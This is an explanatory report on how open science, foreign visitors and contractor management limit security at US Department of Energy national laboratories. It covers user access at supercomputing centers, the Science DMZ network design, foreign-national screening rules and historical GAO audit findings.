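# Open science, foreign visitors and contractor management as limits on security at US national laboratories

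## What are the national laboratories, and who runs and works in them?

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. They design nuclear weapons, run reactors, particle accelerators and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and do research on subjects from battery chemistry to neutrinos. The oldest date from the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Much of their work is open science, meaning unclassified research that scientists intend to publish. Many of the people who do it are foreign nationals (people who are not US citizens). At all but one of the laboratories, a university or company employs the staff and runs the site under a government contract.

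These arrangements have served science well, but each makes security harder. A laboratory that lets thousands of outside scientists use its X-ray source each year cannot, in practice, require them all to hold security clearances. A search of US police and intelligence records will usually turn up little about a person who has lived mostly abroad. An official in Washington who thinks a laboratory employee is careless with secrets has to raise the matter with the contractor that employs that person. The rest of this report covers which security measures are ruled out by open science, foreign researchers and contractor operation, which are weakened, and which remain possible but burdensome.

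Critics have long said that the laboratories are good at science and bad at secrecy. Amid allegations of Chinese spying, a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers to the president, wrote that the department had "embodied science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". The panel blamed management and culture for the lapses, and wanted the laboratories to keep recruiting immigrants and hosting foreign scientists.

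### Weapons work and open science

Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Their legal name is "national security laboratories", though "weapons laboratories" is plainer. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department, has overseen them since 2000. According to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service paper, they spent about $10.7 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024, half the total for the 16 contractor-run laboratories. By comparison, Ames, a materials laboratory in Iowa, spent $39 million.

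Los Alamos began as a closed town with guarded boundaries and few ways in or out. The town has long been open, but the three weapons laboratories still have fences, guards and alarms that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board panel found formidable. The panel knew of only a few cases in which an outsider could have forced a way in. It worried that a foreign agent didn't need to use force and could simply apply for a pass and start a conversation. Since April 2025, the law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of these laboratories unless the government grants a waiver.

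Most of the other laboratories belong to the department's Office of Science, and they look more like university campuses with very large instruments. Argonne, outside Chicago, has an X-ray source called the Advanced Photon Source and a supercomputer called Aurora. Fermilab, also near Chicago, studies particle physics and is building a neutrino experiment with more than 1,400 scientists from over 35 countries. Machines like these are user facilities, where researchers from elsewhere can apply for time and work in person or over the network. The Office of Science has 27 such facilities, which serve nearly 40,000 users a year.

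Secret and open work are not neatly divided between laboratories, though. Work for the Department of Homeland Security and other customers outside the Energy Department accounted for a third of Idaho National Laboratory's operating costs in fiscal 2023, and the laboratory's tasks include protecting critical infrastructure and preventing nuclear proliferation. The weapons laboratories also do unclassified research and have long hosted foreign scientists to help with it. The 1999 panel thought some of those scientists' contributions were so unusual that they were nearly irreplaceable. A single rule for a whole laboratory is therefore likely to be too strict for some of its buildings and too loose for others.

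Open research can still be useful to a rival. At a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), the chemist Geraldine Richmond, a former under secretary of the department, defined open science as work that will end up in the scientific literature. Plenty of applied research ends up there too. Gallo found that between fiscal 2007 and 2024, basic research fell from 38% to 21% of federally funded work at all the government's contractor-run research centers, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. Some of those centers belong to other departments, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the national laboratories. If the laboratories have followed the same trend, a larger part of their unclassified work now has an obvious commercial or military use.

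Laboratories separate classified from unclassified work more strictly on their computers than in their buildings. A laboratory keeps its classified work on a separate network that has no connection to the internet and that only people with a clearance may use. Email, business records and the traffic of outside researchers go over an unclassified network. A hacker who breaks into the unclassified network does not gain access to the classified one, but an insider can still carry information between the two on a disk or in their head.

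### Government ownership, contractor operation

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project, and the University of California operated Los Alamos for it. The 1999 panel thought them an unlikely pair because they shared almost nothing in culture or mission. But the government wanted to keep control of bomb material, and it needed academic scientists and industrial firms who were not going to become soldiers or civil servants. According to the Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024), the government met both needs with a flexible agreement under which it owned the site and a contractor ran it. Officials later named this a management and operating contract, and the department still uses it for nearly all its laboratories.

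Under such a contract, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, sets the mission and reimburses the costs. The operating contractor (the university, company or consortium that holds the contract) hires the scientists, runs the laboratory day to day and earns a fee on top of its costs. The department also keeps a small office of its own employees at each laboratory to oversee the work.

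Contractor management has outlived the war. Gallo gives the usual reason, which is that federal rules on pay and hiring make it hard for the government to recruit scientists, and most of those rules do not apply to a contractor's employees. Higinbotham, in an overview for Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, pointed out that contractor researchers can also hold copyrights, consult for industry and take part in start-ups that use the laboratory's technology. A laboratory that wants to compete with universities and companies for staff has good reason to protect these freedoms, but they also give its staff more outside ties for a security officer to track.

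The government's relationships with its laboratory contractors tend to last. Federal rules allow a first term of up to five years, with each renewal adding up to five more, and they encourage long contracts because stability helps a laboratory keep good people. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State has operated under the same contract since 1964. In return for their long commitment, contractors get access to government data, including sensitive data, that an ordinary supplier would not see.

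Some operating contractors are universities. Stanford runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, Princeton runs a fusion laboratory, Iowa State runs Ames and the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley. Other contractors are companies that their owners set up to run a laboratory. Brookhaven's contractor, on Long Island, is a partnership of Stony Brook University and Battelle, a research organization that helps run several laboratories. Los Alamos's contractor is Triad National Security, which belongs to Battelle, the Texas A&M system and the University of California, which also ran the laboratory in 1943. The government itself runs only one laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which is based partly in Pittsburgh.

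Laboratories run by contractors must still follow the department's rules. Berkeley Lab (2026), for instance, tells foreign applicants that it must follow the department's order on access for non-citizens because it is a federal contractor. It is less clear what the government can do when a contractor falls short, and people have long disagreed about whether it supervises too little or too much. Congress's auditors put the department's contract management on their list of high risks for waste and abuse in the early 1990s, and parts of it are still there. In 2013, by contrast, three think tanks with quite different politics complained that hundreds of employees in the department's site offices were second-guessing laboratory managers, making routine decisions slower and more expensive.

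### Who is on site, and who is logged in

Federal employees are a small minority of this workforce. In 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board panel reported that the whole department had more than 11,000 federal employees and more than 100,000 contract employees, or about nine contract workers for each civil servant. Some 34,000 of the contract employees worked in the nuclear weapons complex, almost 21,000 of them at the three weapons laboratories. Those figures are now out of date. In February 2025, by Senator Martin Heinrich's account at the Senate hearing, the department abruptly laid off 1,800 federal employees and then tried to rehire some of them.

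At an open-science laboratory, outsiders can outnumber the staff over a year. The table gives fiscal 2023 figures for four laboratories, taken from *At a Glance* (2025), a set of laboratory profiles from Ames National Laboratory.

| Laboratory | Employees (full-time equivalent) | Facility users | Visiting scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 3,994 | 7,135 | 2,030 |
| Brookhaven | 2,754 | 3,583 | 2,734 |
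| Fermilab | 2,137 | 2,395 | 1,721 |
| Idaho | 6,475 | 996 | 52 |

Argonne had more than two outsiders for every employee, while Idaho, where reactors and security work dominate, had about one outsider for every six employees. The two counts are not quite comparable, because a user who spends three days at a beamline counts the same as one who comes back every month. Staff may well be the majority on a typical day. Argonne also listed 474 joint faculty, who hold posts at both the laboratory and a university, and several hundred students.

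Foreign nationals are found in all of these groups, but rarely among the federal staff. The department calls foreign nationals who need access to a laboratory "visitors" if they come for a short time and "assignees" if they stay longer. Recent bills draw the line at 30 consecutive days. Officials check both groups before letting them in.

How many foreign nationals are there? The number that politicians quote most often is 40,000. At the 2025 hearing Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, used it to argue that one in five foreign scientists in the laboratories is Chinese or Russian, since about 8,000 of the 40,000 came from those two countries. The figures are real, but they count everyone to whom the laboratories gave access in fiscal 2023. AIP's FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, noted in 2024 that many of these people were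 presumably users of the big shared machines. Some will have stayed a few days. (The Office of Science's figure of nearly 40,000 facility users is a different count, and it includes Americans.)

Later figures for Chinese nationals are more detailed. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton gave a total of about 3,200 whom the department approved for access to sites, information or technology in fiscal 2024, leaving out permanent residents of the United States. For fiscal 2025, a letter from Cotton and Senator Mike Lee, which the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) released, broke the department's data down by type of access:

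- about 1,900 short visits
- about 1,300 long-term research assignments
- about 2,100 people in formal employment
- more than 5,000 uses of user facilities, in person or remotely

These figures do not add up to 10,000 different people, because the last line counts occasions and the same person may appear under more than one heading. A physicist who logs in every month, for example, could be counted a dozen times. A rule about who may physically enter the laboratories would miss part of the access that worries the senators. It would also affect many people besides short-term visitors, because the laboratories employ about as many Chinese nationals as they receive on short visits.

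The laboratories hire foreign scientists because so much of the talent comes from abroad. Non-citizens earned 27% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 1985 and 40% in 1995, according to the 1999 panel. Richmond told the senators in 2025 that 60% of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the country were born abroad. Many of them have since become citizens, so a restriction on foreign nationals would not affect them. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the science laboratories in the first Trump administration and now favors a ban on Chinese nationals, mentioned with approval that four laboratory directors in his time were naturalized Americans.

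### Fermi, Bethe and Fuchs

Both sides of the argument about foreign scientists cite the Manhattan Project for support. Enrico Fermi came from Italy and Hans Bethe from Germany, both of which were at war with the United States. Edward Teller and John von Neumann came from Hungary, and Stanislaw Ulam from Poland. The 1999 panel thought the bomb might never have been finished without immigrants, and Heinrich said in 2025 that the department would not exist without Fermi and Bethe.

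Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The panel used his case to show that drawing on foreign talent brings in some people whose loyalties lie elsewhere. But a bar on citizens of hostile countries would not have kept him out, because he had become a citizen of Britain, an ally.

The émigrés are also an imperfect precedent. Cotton told the hearing that he objected to foreign nationals coming to the laboratories, but not to naturalized citizens or permanent residents. Fermi and Bethe had moved to America permanently, so their record is a stronger argument for recruiting immigrants than for admitting a researcher who plans to go home in a year.

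## Why does open research need networks and buildings that outsiders can enter?

Federal policy has leaned against restricting unclassified research since 1985, and the national laboratories' largest machines exist for scientists who work elsewhere. A laboratory could, in principle, publish all its findings without admitting outsiders, but it would not be serving those scientists as intended.

### Directive 189

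In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan responded to Soviet spying by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189, which remains the government's basic policy on research meant for publication. Intelligence studies had found that Eastern Bloc collectors aimed a small but significant part of their effort at universities and federal laboratories. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, had concluded that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for little of it.

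The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) concerns "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The term excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the agency funding the work should use classification, and should decide whether to classify the work before awarding the money. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

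The policy applies to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it reaches the national laboratories. It contains nothing about citizenship or buildings, and it gives no foreign scientist a right to a badge. Congress can also set rules by statute about who may take part in a project, as it did for the weapons laboratories in 2025, even if those rules are read as restricting the "conduct" of research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described academics' relief at the directive but pointed to a loophole in its wording and in the memorandum sent to the Cabinet with it.

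Export control is the exception that researchers meet most often. If a laboratory releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Commerce Department rules exempt technology that arises from fundamental research, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). The exemption holds only while the researchers accept no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If a laboratory reserves the right to hold back a paper as a precaution, it may therefore lose the exemption and need licenses for the foreign members of the team.

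Successive governments have kept the directive. The Defense Department told its research managers in 2008 to follow it, and repeated the instruction in a memo that the Federation of American Scientists (2010) published. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the framework "has largely persisted". JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2024 that the directive's principles were still valid, although commercial inventions now matter more to the military and academic research is closer to the market than in 1985.

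The government now puts more conditions on the people who do open research, though these conditions don't stop them from publishing their results. Researchers must disclose foreign ties, and they may not join certain foreign talent programs. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation announced plans that month to stop its money from paying for work with foreign organizations that other agencies have flagged as security risks.

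Energy Department officials have also grown less comfortable relying on classification alone. In *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison* (2026), the chief of staff of the department's science office told a House committee that the old model "does not fully account for today's reality", because unclassified work can still carry high risk. He also warned against blanket prohibitions. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) followed in August, stating that American research "remains open and is more secure" after the disclosure rules of the first Trump administration. Mayer Brown's lawyers call the directive "still-current" but under pressure, which seems fair.

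### From proposal to login

Suppose an astrophysicist at a German university wants to simulate exploding stars on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, the facility's guide for new users, describes the steps. Parts of the guide date from the time of an older machine, Summit, so some details may have changed.

The astrophysicist applies for computer time with a proposal. The largest awards come from INCITE, an annual competition that typically gives a project millions of processor-hours. Smaller awards are available all year, and a laboratory council and independent referees decide who gets them. In a closed organization, managers decide what the computer is for, and employees get access if their jobs require it. Oak Ridge cannot follow that "need to know" rule because the outsider supplies the idea, and the laboratory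 wants the best ideas it can get.

The only part of the rule that remains is a review by the laboratory's export-control staff, who check each approved project for sensitive or proprietary data. If they find any, the security team arranges a call with the project leader about how to protect it. The reviewers depend heavily on what the scientists tell them. A 2020 copy of the OLCF policies made users "strictly responsible" for knowing whether their data fell under export control.

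Next, UT-Battelle, the contractor that operates Oak Ridge, signs a user agreement with the university that employs the astrophysicist. If the astrophysicist breaks security rules, the laboratory can close the account, but it can't discipline or dismiss the person as an employer could. Employing every user would be impractical, because the Energy Department's large scientific facilities serve researchers from many organizations. Testimony to Congress by the American Physical Society, or APS (2025), puts the total at 2,400 institutions, including 400 private companies.

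The laboratory then has to establish who the astrophysicist is, even though they may never visit Tennessee. An employer with secrets to protect would interview a recruit, investigate their past and hand over a badge in person. For some machines, Oak Ridge accepts proof of identity before a notary (OLCF, *Documents and Forms*) or by video conference (OLCF, *Overview*). Foreign nationals also fill in a form for the laboratory's personnel access system, and approval for computer-only access takes 15 to 35 days. A security clearance would take far longer, and the government gives clearances only to citizens. The awards last a year at most, so a long investigation could use up much of the scientist's awarded computing time.

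The project leader, who is usually an outsider too, must approve each new account. At a company, a line manager and a personnel office would do this, and they would also know when someone quits. Oak Ridge has no easy way to learn that a doctoral student in Germany has left the group.

The rules are similar at NERSC, the supercomputing center that Berkeley Lab runs for open research. NERSC's *Account Policies* let a project leader remove a member at any time, or set an end date in advance for someone like a summer intern. In those cases the account closes at once. But when a whole project lapses, its members can still log in for 14 days and then have another 60 days to fetch their data. NERSC allows this time because the files are the scientists' own work, and there may be many of them.

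Now the astrophysicist can log in from Germany. A closed organization would require them to use a laptop that it owns and manages, or to work inside the building. Oak Ridge doesn't manage the user's computer and can't vouch for the university network it is connected to. It sends the user a small fob that shows a new six-digit code every 30 seconds. The user types a private PIN followed by the code. Each code works only once, so a thief can't log in with just an old password. The fob helps less if an intruder already controls the user's computer and waits for them to log in, and intruders have entered research centers through legitimate users' accounts before.

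Finally, outside researchers need to copy their results back to their own institutions. Many companies block or inspect large outgoing transfers because a sudden one is a common sign of data theft, but at a supercomputing center these transfers are usually simulation results. Oak Ridge has dedicated machines, called data transfer nodes, that move files quickly between its systems and outside networks.

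Buildings raise the same difficulty. A chemist awarded three days at an X-ray source needs to bring samples, mount them in the beam and adjust the experiment as the first measurements come in, often at night. The staff scientist who runs the instrument helps, and so teaches the visitor how it works. Escorting such visitors constantly would take a great many escorts. Ison described the usual compromise, in which laboratories physically and electronically separate sensitive and classified work and leave the rest of the site fairly open.

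### Why firewalls slow down science

Nearly every organization has a firewall, a device that examines traffic between two networks and blocks whatever breaks its rules. A firewall that works well for email can make a long-distance transfer of scientific data almost unusable, because computers send data more slowly when a piece of it goes missing.

Most large transfers use a set of rules called the Transmission Control Protocol, or TCP. The sending computer cuts a file into segments, commonly of 1,460 bytes. It sends a batch of them, known as the window, and waits for the receiver to confirm their arrival. If every segment arrives, it makes the window one segment larger on the next round trip. If a segment is lost, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and cuts the window in half. It then enlarges the window again by one segment per round trip.

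A little algebra shows how much this costs. Say the window reaches *W* segments before a loss. It falls to *W*/2 and needs *W*/2 round trips to recover, and on each trip it carries 3*W*/4 segments on average. The sender therefore gets about 3*W*²/8 segments through between one loss and the next. If the network loses a fraction *p* of all segments, that number must also equal 1/*p*, so *W* is proportional to 1/√*p*. Leaving out a constant close to one, this gives a rule of thumb that network engineers call the Mathis equation:

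throughput ≤ (segment size ÷ round-trip time) × 1/√(loss rate)

A plausible round-trip time between Tennessee and California is 50 milliseconds. A segment of 1,460 bytes is 11,680 bits, and dividing by 0.05 seconds gives 233,600 bits per second. If one segment in every 10,000 is lost, the second factor is 100, so the transfer can reach only about 23 megabits per second, however fast the cable is. The table shows how this limit rises when fewer segments are lost.

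| Segments lost | Maximum speed at 50 ms | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 Mbit/s | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 234 Mbit/s | 9.5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 2,336 Mbit/s | 57 minutes |

Cutting losses a hundredfold makes the transfer ten times faster. A single stream could lose at most about one segment in 1.8 billion and still fill a 10-gigabit-per-second connection over the same distance.

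Distance affects transfer speed as much as packet loss does. Inside a laboratory, where a round trip might take one millisecond, a loss rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows more than a gigabit per second. Office staff therefore won't notice a firewall problem that makes a collaborator 2,000 miles away wait four days for a file.

Firewalls lose segments because they were designed for office traffic. A typical firewall spreads thousands of small connections over several processors, each much slower than the whole link. A scientific transfer arrives in bursts as one very large connection, which a single processor handles. The processor's short queue overflows, and the firewall discards the excess. Real transfers are often faster than the figures in the table, because newer versions of TCP recover faster than the rule of thumb implies, larger segments help, and good transfer programs open many streams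 at once. A given loss rate still slows transfers more the farther they travel.

### The Science DMZ

Removing the firewall altogether would expose every office computer. Around 2010, engineers at ESnet, the Energy Department's network for its laboratories, coined the term "Science DMZ" for a compromise. Companies already used "DMZ", short for demilitarized zone, for the part of a network that holds public machines such as web servers. A Science DMZ is a separate zone near the edge of a laboratory's network reserved for large data transfers. Personnel files, email and ordinary desktops stay behind the firewall.

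Traffic to the zone passes through a router, which can check where each packet comes from and which service it is addressed to without slowing it down. The transfer machines run almost no other software, since every extra program is another possible way in. A monitoring system checks a copy of the traffic for suspicious patterns and can make the router block the source of an attack.

The laboratory gives up the ability to inspect traffic before letting it in. A firewall can hold a packet while it examines the contents, but a monitor working from a copy may raise the alarm after the first packets have already arrived. Without a firewall in front of them, the transfer machines also depend on administrators to install updates promptly. An intruder with a stolen login may look just like a scientist collecting results, and the design mostly limits how far such an intruder can get.

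NERSC has made similar choices inside its own systems. Under its appropriate use policy of January 2019, NERSC relies mainly on passwords and on file permissions, which control who can open a file. Its networks add no encryption of their own. The stated reason is "to facilitate open science". In return, users give up their privacy. NERSC monitors the content of all activity on its systems, may keep copies of files and messages indefinitely, and may pass what it finds to law enforcement in the United States or abroad. It also forbids classified and export-controlled material, so a break-in would do less harm if users obey.

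### What computing centers require of users

Logging in with a password alone is now the exception. NERSC requires a second proof of identity, and Oak Ridge requires a fob or a phone app for most of its large machines. Oak Ridge has kept a smaller "Open" zone where users need only a password, according to OLCF's *Authenticating*.

Rules on nationality vary more. NERSC generally admits foreign nationals, whether they connect from the United States or from abroad, but warns that federal rules may exclude citizens of sanctioned or embargoed countries. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado excludes citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea. Idaho National Laboratory's *High Performance Computing* page instead refers users to the Treasury Department's sanctions list. The access policy in the Idaho laboratory's *INL Computing Facility*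 guide also limits where users may connect from, allowing only the United States and the country of their home institution.

These rules come from economic sanctions, which the US government imposes for many reasons besides the risk of scientific espionage. The Colorado list includes Cuba and Sudan but not China or Russia, whose citizens worry Congress most. A Chinese astrophysicist could therefore pass Colorado's nationality rule, though other checks might still stop them. The rules also define foreigners differently. A 2008 version of the NERSC policy counted US permanent residents as foreign nationals, while the Colorado rule depends on citizenship.

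The Defense Department also runs supercomputers for unclassified work, but its system is more closed. Under the DoD HPC Modernization Program's *Visit Request* procedure, the security office will not process a foreign user's request until there is an agreement between the two governments. This is workable for a military program with a few allied partners, but a center that serves thousands of university scientists would probably lose most of its foreign users under such a rule.

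New federal guidance on security for scientific computing has been slow. The August 2026 White House strategy called for cybersecurity guidelines for researchers and research institutions, but Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) described the strategy as "sparse on the details". For now, the centers largely decide for themselves how to balance openness and security within the department's general orders.

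In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach* accused the department of getting that balance wrong. Its investigators wrote that people and institutions with ties to China's defense research had gained access to advanced computing through department-funded researchers, which they called a fundamental breakdown in security. The summary of their findings is more cautious about harm, describing computers that "may be exploited" to help a rival. It also groups inadequate vetting of collaborators with leaks through publications and open software repositories. Better vetting could address the first problem, but no login rule would stop the leaks, because they are part of how open science works.

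### What does open science give away?

Defenders of openness think it adds to the country's security as well as its knowledge. Other scientists can find the mistakes in a published result and build on the parts that are right. According to the Congressional Research Service, controls that protect research may also slow it down, and slower research can itself weaken national security.

In 1999, the physicist Sidney Drell, who sat on that year's presidential advisory panel, argued to the Senate that countries that respect free inquiry have fared much better than those that isolate their scientists (AIP, *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs*, 1999). The historical pattern is suggestive, but free countries have often been richer too, so it's hard to tell how much of their success came from open laboratories. Drell also believed that the weapons laboratories could have both excellent science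 and excellent protection against espionage.

Even the department's sharpest critics accept part of this argument. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee behind *Containment Breach*, opened a July 2026 hearing by crediting American scientific leadership to a research system "rooted in openness, innovation, and excellence", according to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026). The dispute is mostly about what leaves the laboratories besides published papers.

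Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in February 2025 that she supported open science, but that scientists don't share everything. She said thieves often target the part of basic research that requires the most time and money, such as the data, the know-how and the knowledge of what doesn't work. For instance, a paper on a new battery material might give the recipe that succeeded and leave out forty that failed. A competitor who knew about the failures could save months of work.

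This is a serious objection to the view that research meant for publication has nothing worth stealing. In her answer, Puglisi did not estimate how often such losses occur or what they cost, and they would be hard to measure. Some of the data would have become public anyway, since federal policy requires researchers to release the data behind their publications. But failed attempts and practical tricks usually stay in notebooks and people's heads.

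Published work can matter to a rival's military as well. The House committee described an American professor who had worked extensively on department-funded projects and who did fundamental research on nitrogen with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Chinese sources, the nitrogen research contributed to high-yield explosives and to nuclear weapons development. Chinese institutions have reasons to exaggerate the military value of their projects, so the claim needs some caution. If the claim is right, the line that Directive 189 draws around fundamental research left out an important military risk.

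Senator James Risch of Idaho told the same Senate hearing that America should never have given China its open science, but that the "ship has sailed". Richmond, the former under secretary, was closer to Puglisi's position than the tone of the hearing suggested. She feared that Congress would restrict people even where the work was truly open, but she also named artificial intelligence, quantum science, biotechnology and batteries among the fields that the laboratories considered extraordinarily high-risk, and wanted university scientists to know about the risk.

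Puglisi's point also applies more to some kinds of access than to others. The astrophysicist in Germany mostly runs their own program and collects their own results. They learn little about how Oak Ridge's scientists work, unless another group has left its files readable by anyone on the system. A researcher who spends a year at a laboratory bench sees the failed experiments and learns how to run the instruments. If know-how is the main thing at risk, that researcher deserves closer attention than the much larger number of people who only log in.

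## How are foreign visitors screened, and how well has it worked?

A foreign national doesn't need a security clearance to do unclassified work at a national laboratory, but nearly always needs an approval. The rules for granting one are in the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order that replaced the 2021 version on March 31, 2026. Hosts, records checks and approvals were already part of the system in the 1980s. The 2026 order incorporates the legal ban on citizens of the four covered countries at the weapons laboratories. It also adds questions about applicants' backgrounds and further reviews by research topic. People who already had an approval answer the new questions only when they renew it.

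An order of this kind binds a contractor once it is part of its contract. Fermilab lists the new order as part of its contract from April 2, two days after the department issued it.

### From request to departure

Each foreign visitor has a host, an employee of the department or the operating contractor who takes responsibility for the visitor. The host must know the field well enough to understand what the visitor will be doing. The visit request lists the information or technology involved, the area the visitor will enter, the dates and the department program that would benefit. This information goes into a national database, the Foreign Access Central Tracking System, which only US citizens may use.

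Researchers from most countries supply a CV that covers every job since they turned 18. Those with ties to a "country of risk" (the department's term for the countries that worry it most) or to a state sponsor of terrorism fill in a longer questionnaire. They list their publications and coauthors, recent doctoral advisers and patents. They must also disclose money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years, service in its military or intelligence agencies, and close relatives who work for that government.

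The laboratory then looks at nationality. Under the order, a national of a sensitive country is anyone who was born there, holds its citizenship or works for an employer there. A Canadian citizen born in Beijing therefore counts as Chinese, and so does a British engineer employed by a company in Shanghai. Permanent residents of the United States count as foreign nationals, but dual citizens of the United States and another country do not. The ban at the weapons laboratories is narrower and covers only citizens and agents of the four countries.

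The sensitive countries list determines how much scrutiny a foreign visitor gets. Under an order on intelligence management from the Department of Energy (2026), the department's intelligence office maintains the list. A country need not be an enemy to be listed, since the reasons include nuclear proliferation, terrorism, regional instability and threats to the American economy, among others. In the 1980s the list had 68 countries, including Israel, India and Pakistan. Nationals of listed countries can still be approved, but they face extra reviews, and each approval is limited to two years instead of four.

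Subject matter gets a separate review. Some unclassified subjects are "sensitive" because export controls or other federal rules already cover them. The science and technology risk matrix adds emerging fields that these rules don't cover but that could matter to American competitiveness. At Berkeley Lab, non-citizens who will have access to any sensitive subject must be reviewed before they start work.

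If someone from a country of risk wants to work on a restricted topic in the matrix, the head of the department's local office must first agree to pursue the request. If the office head agrees, the laboratory explains in writing how the visit would benefit the United States, intelligence officers carry out a deeper background check, and an under secretary makes the final decision.

For the ordinary background check, officially called an indices check, the department asks US government agencies whether they hold information on the person. It recommends allowing 45 days for an answer, and the result is valid for two years. In exceptional cases, a local counterintelligence officer can advise on a visitor before the results arrive, but the laboratory may not use this exception to hire someone.

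| Visitor or request | Background check | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|
| From an unlisted country, for ordinary work outside security areas | None required | Laboratory, if the department's local office has delegated the power |
| From most listed countries | Before access, or afterwards for research at most user facilities | Same |
| From a country of risk, on an unrestricted topic | Before access | Same |
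| From a country of risk, on a restricted topic | Deeper check before approval | Under secretary |
| From a state sponsor of terrorism, without US permanent residence | Before access | Deputy secretary or an under secretary |
| Citizen of the four covered countries, at a weapons laboratory | Before access | Energy secretary or NNSA administrator, by a waiver certified to Congress |

Each laboratory also needs a security plan that covers escorts, expert reviews and how many visitors one host can reasonably supervise. Nationals of countries of risk may not host visitors from listed countries. The host must report suspicious activity during the stay. If new information raises doubts about a visitor, the laboratory has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or end access. Staff must close the visitor's database record within 15 days of the visitor's last day.

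Two exemptions limit how much this system restricts open science. First, people can receive information that is already public, or that scientists have documented they will publish, without going through the procedure, provided that the subject is not sensitive. Second, researchers who come to use the large machines at the laboratories outside the NNSA are exempt from the risk matrix review. A Chinese chemist with three days at an X-ray source needs a background check, but no under secretary has to consider whether the experiment touches a restricted topic, as one would if the chemist joined a laboratory team working on that topic. The second exemption makes sense for machines with thousands of short-term users, but it leaves a large share of Chinese access outside the review meant to protect emerging technology.

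### What auditors found in 1988 and 1997

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined an earlier version of this system at the three weapons laboratories. Its report, *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988), started with about 6,700 foreign nationals who had access between January 1986 and September 1987. Auditors reviewed the files of 181 of the 222 from communist countries and 637 of the 675 from other sensitive countries. These samples included so much of each group that chance can hardly explain the results.

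| | Communist countries | Other sensitive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors reviewed | 181 | 637 |
| Background check required | 176 | 77 |
| Results never obtained | 119 | 46 |
| Results arrived after the visit began | 51 | 17 |
| Results arrived in time | 6 | 14 |

The department had results in time for 20 of the 253 people its own rules required it to check. The visitors it let in included three suspected foreign agents. About a tenth of the 637 visitors had links to organizations on the department's classified watch list for suspected nuclear weapons work, and nobody had requested checks on them.

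The department also missed most of the visits that involved sensitive subjects. It had identified one among the 818 visits, and the auditors found at least 37 more. Local offices had supplied 89 of the 248 required security plans. One laboratory turned away a person about whom there was damaging information, and that person later visited another laboratory whose staff didn't know about it.

The number of visitors then rose sharply. The 6,700 people in the first audit came over 21 months, or about 3,800 a year, including about 500 from sensitive countries. GAO's *DOE Security* (1996) put the average for 1993 to mid-1996 at nearly 6,000 a year. By 1996 there were almost 7,000 visits, and visits from sensitive countries had averaged about 1,800 a year since 1994.

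Los Alamos and Sandia began checking fewer visitors in August 1994, under a partial exemption granted by the department. They requested checks only on visitors who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. Officials cited paperwork costs and backlogs, which had forced some visitors to cancel. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) compared the results with those at Livermore, which had not sought an exemption.

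| Laboratory | Share checked | Background checks | Visits from sensitive countries, 1994–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |

The difference was even greater for Chinese visitors, of whom Livermore checked 39%, Los Alamos 2% and Sandia 1%. The auditors documented 13 people with suspected intelligence connections who got into Los Alamos or Sandia without a check, but could not confirm that any of these visits had harmed national security.

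About 4% of the checks the department obtained turned up derogatory information. If the same share applied to the roughly 4,600 visits without a check, checks would have turned up such information for about 180 of them. This estimate is rough because the laboratories didn't choose at random whom to check.

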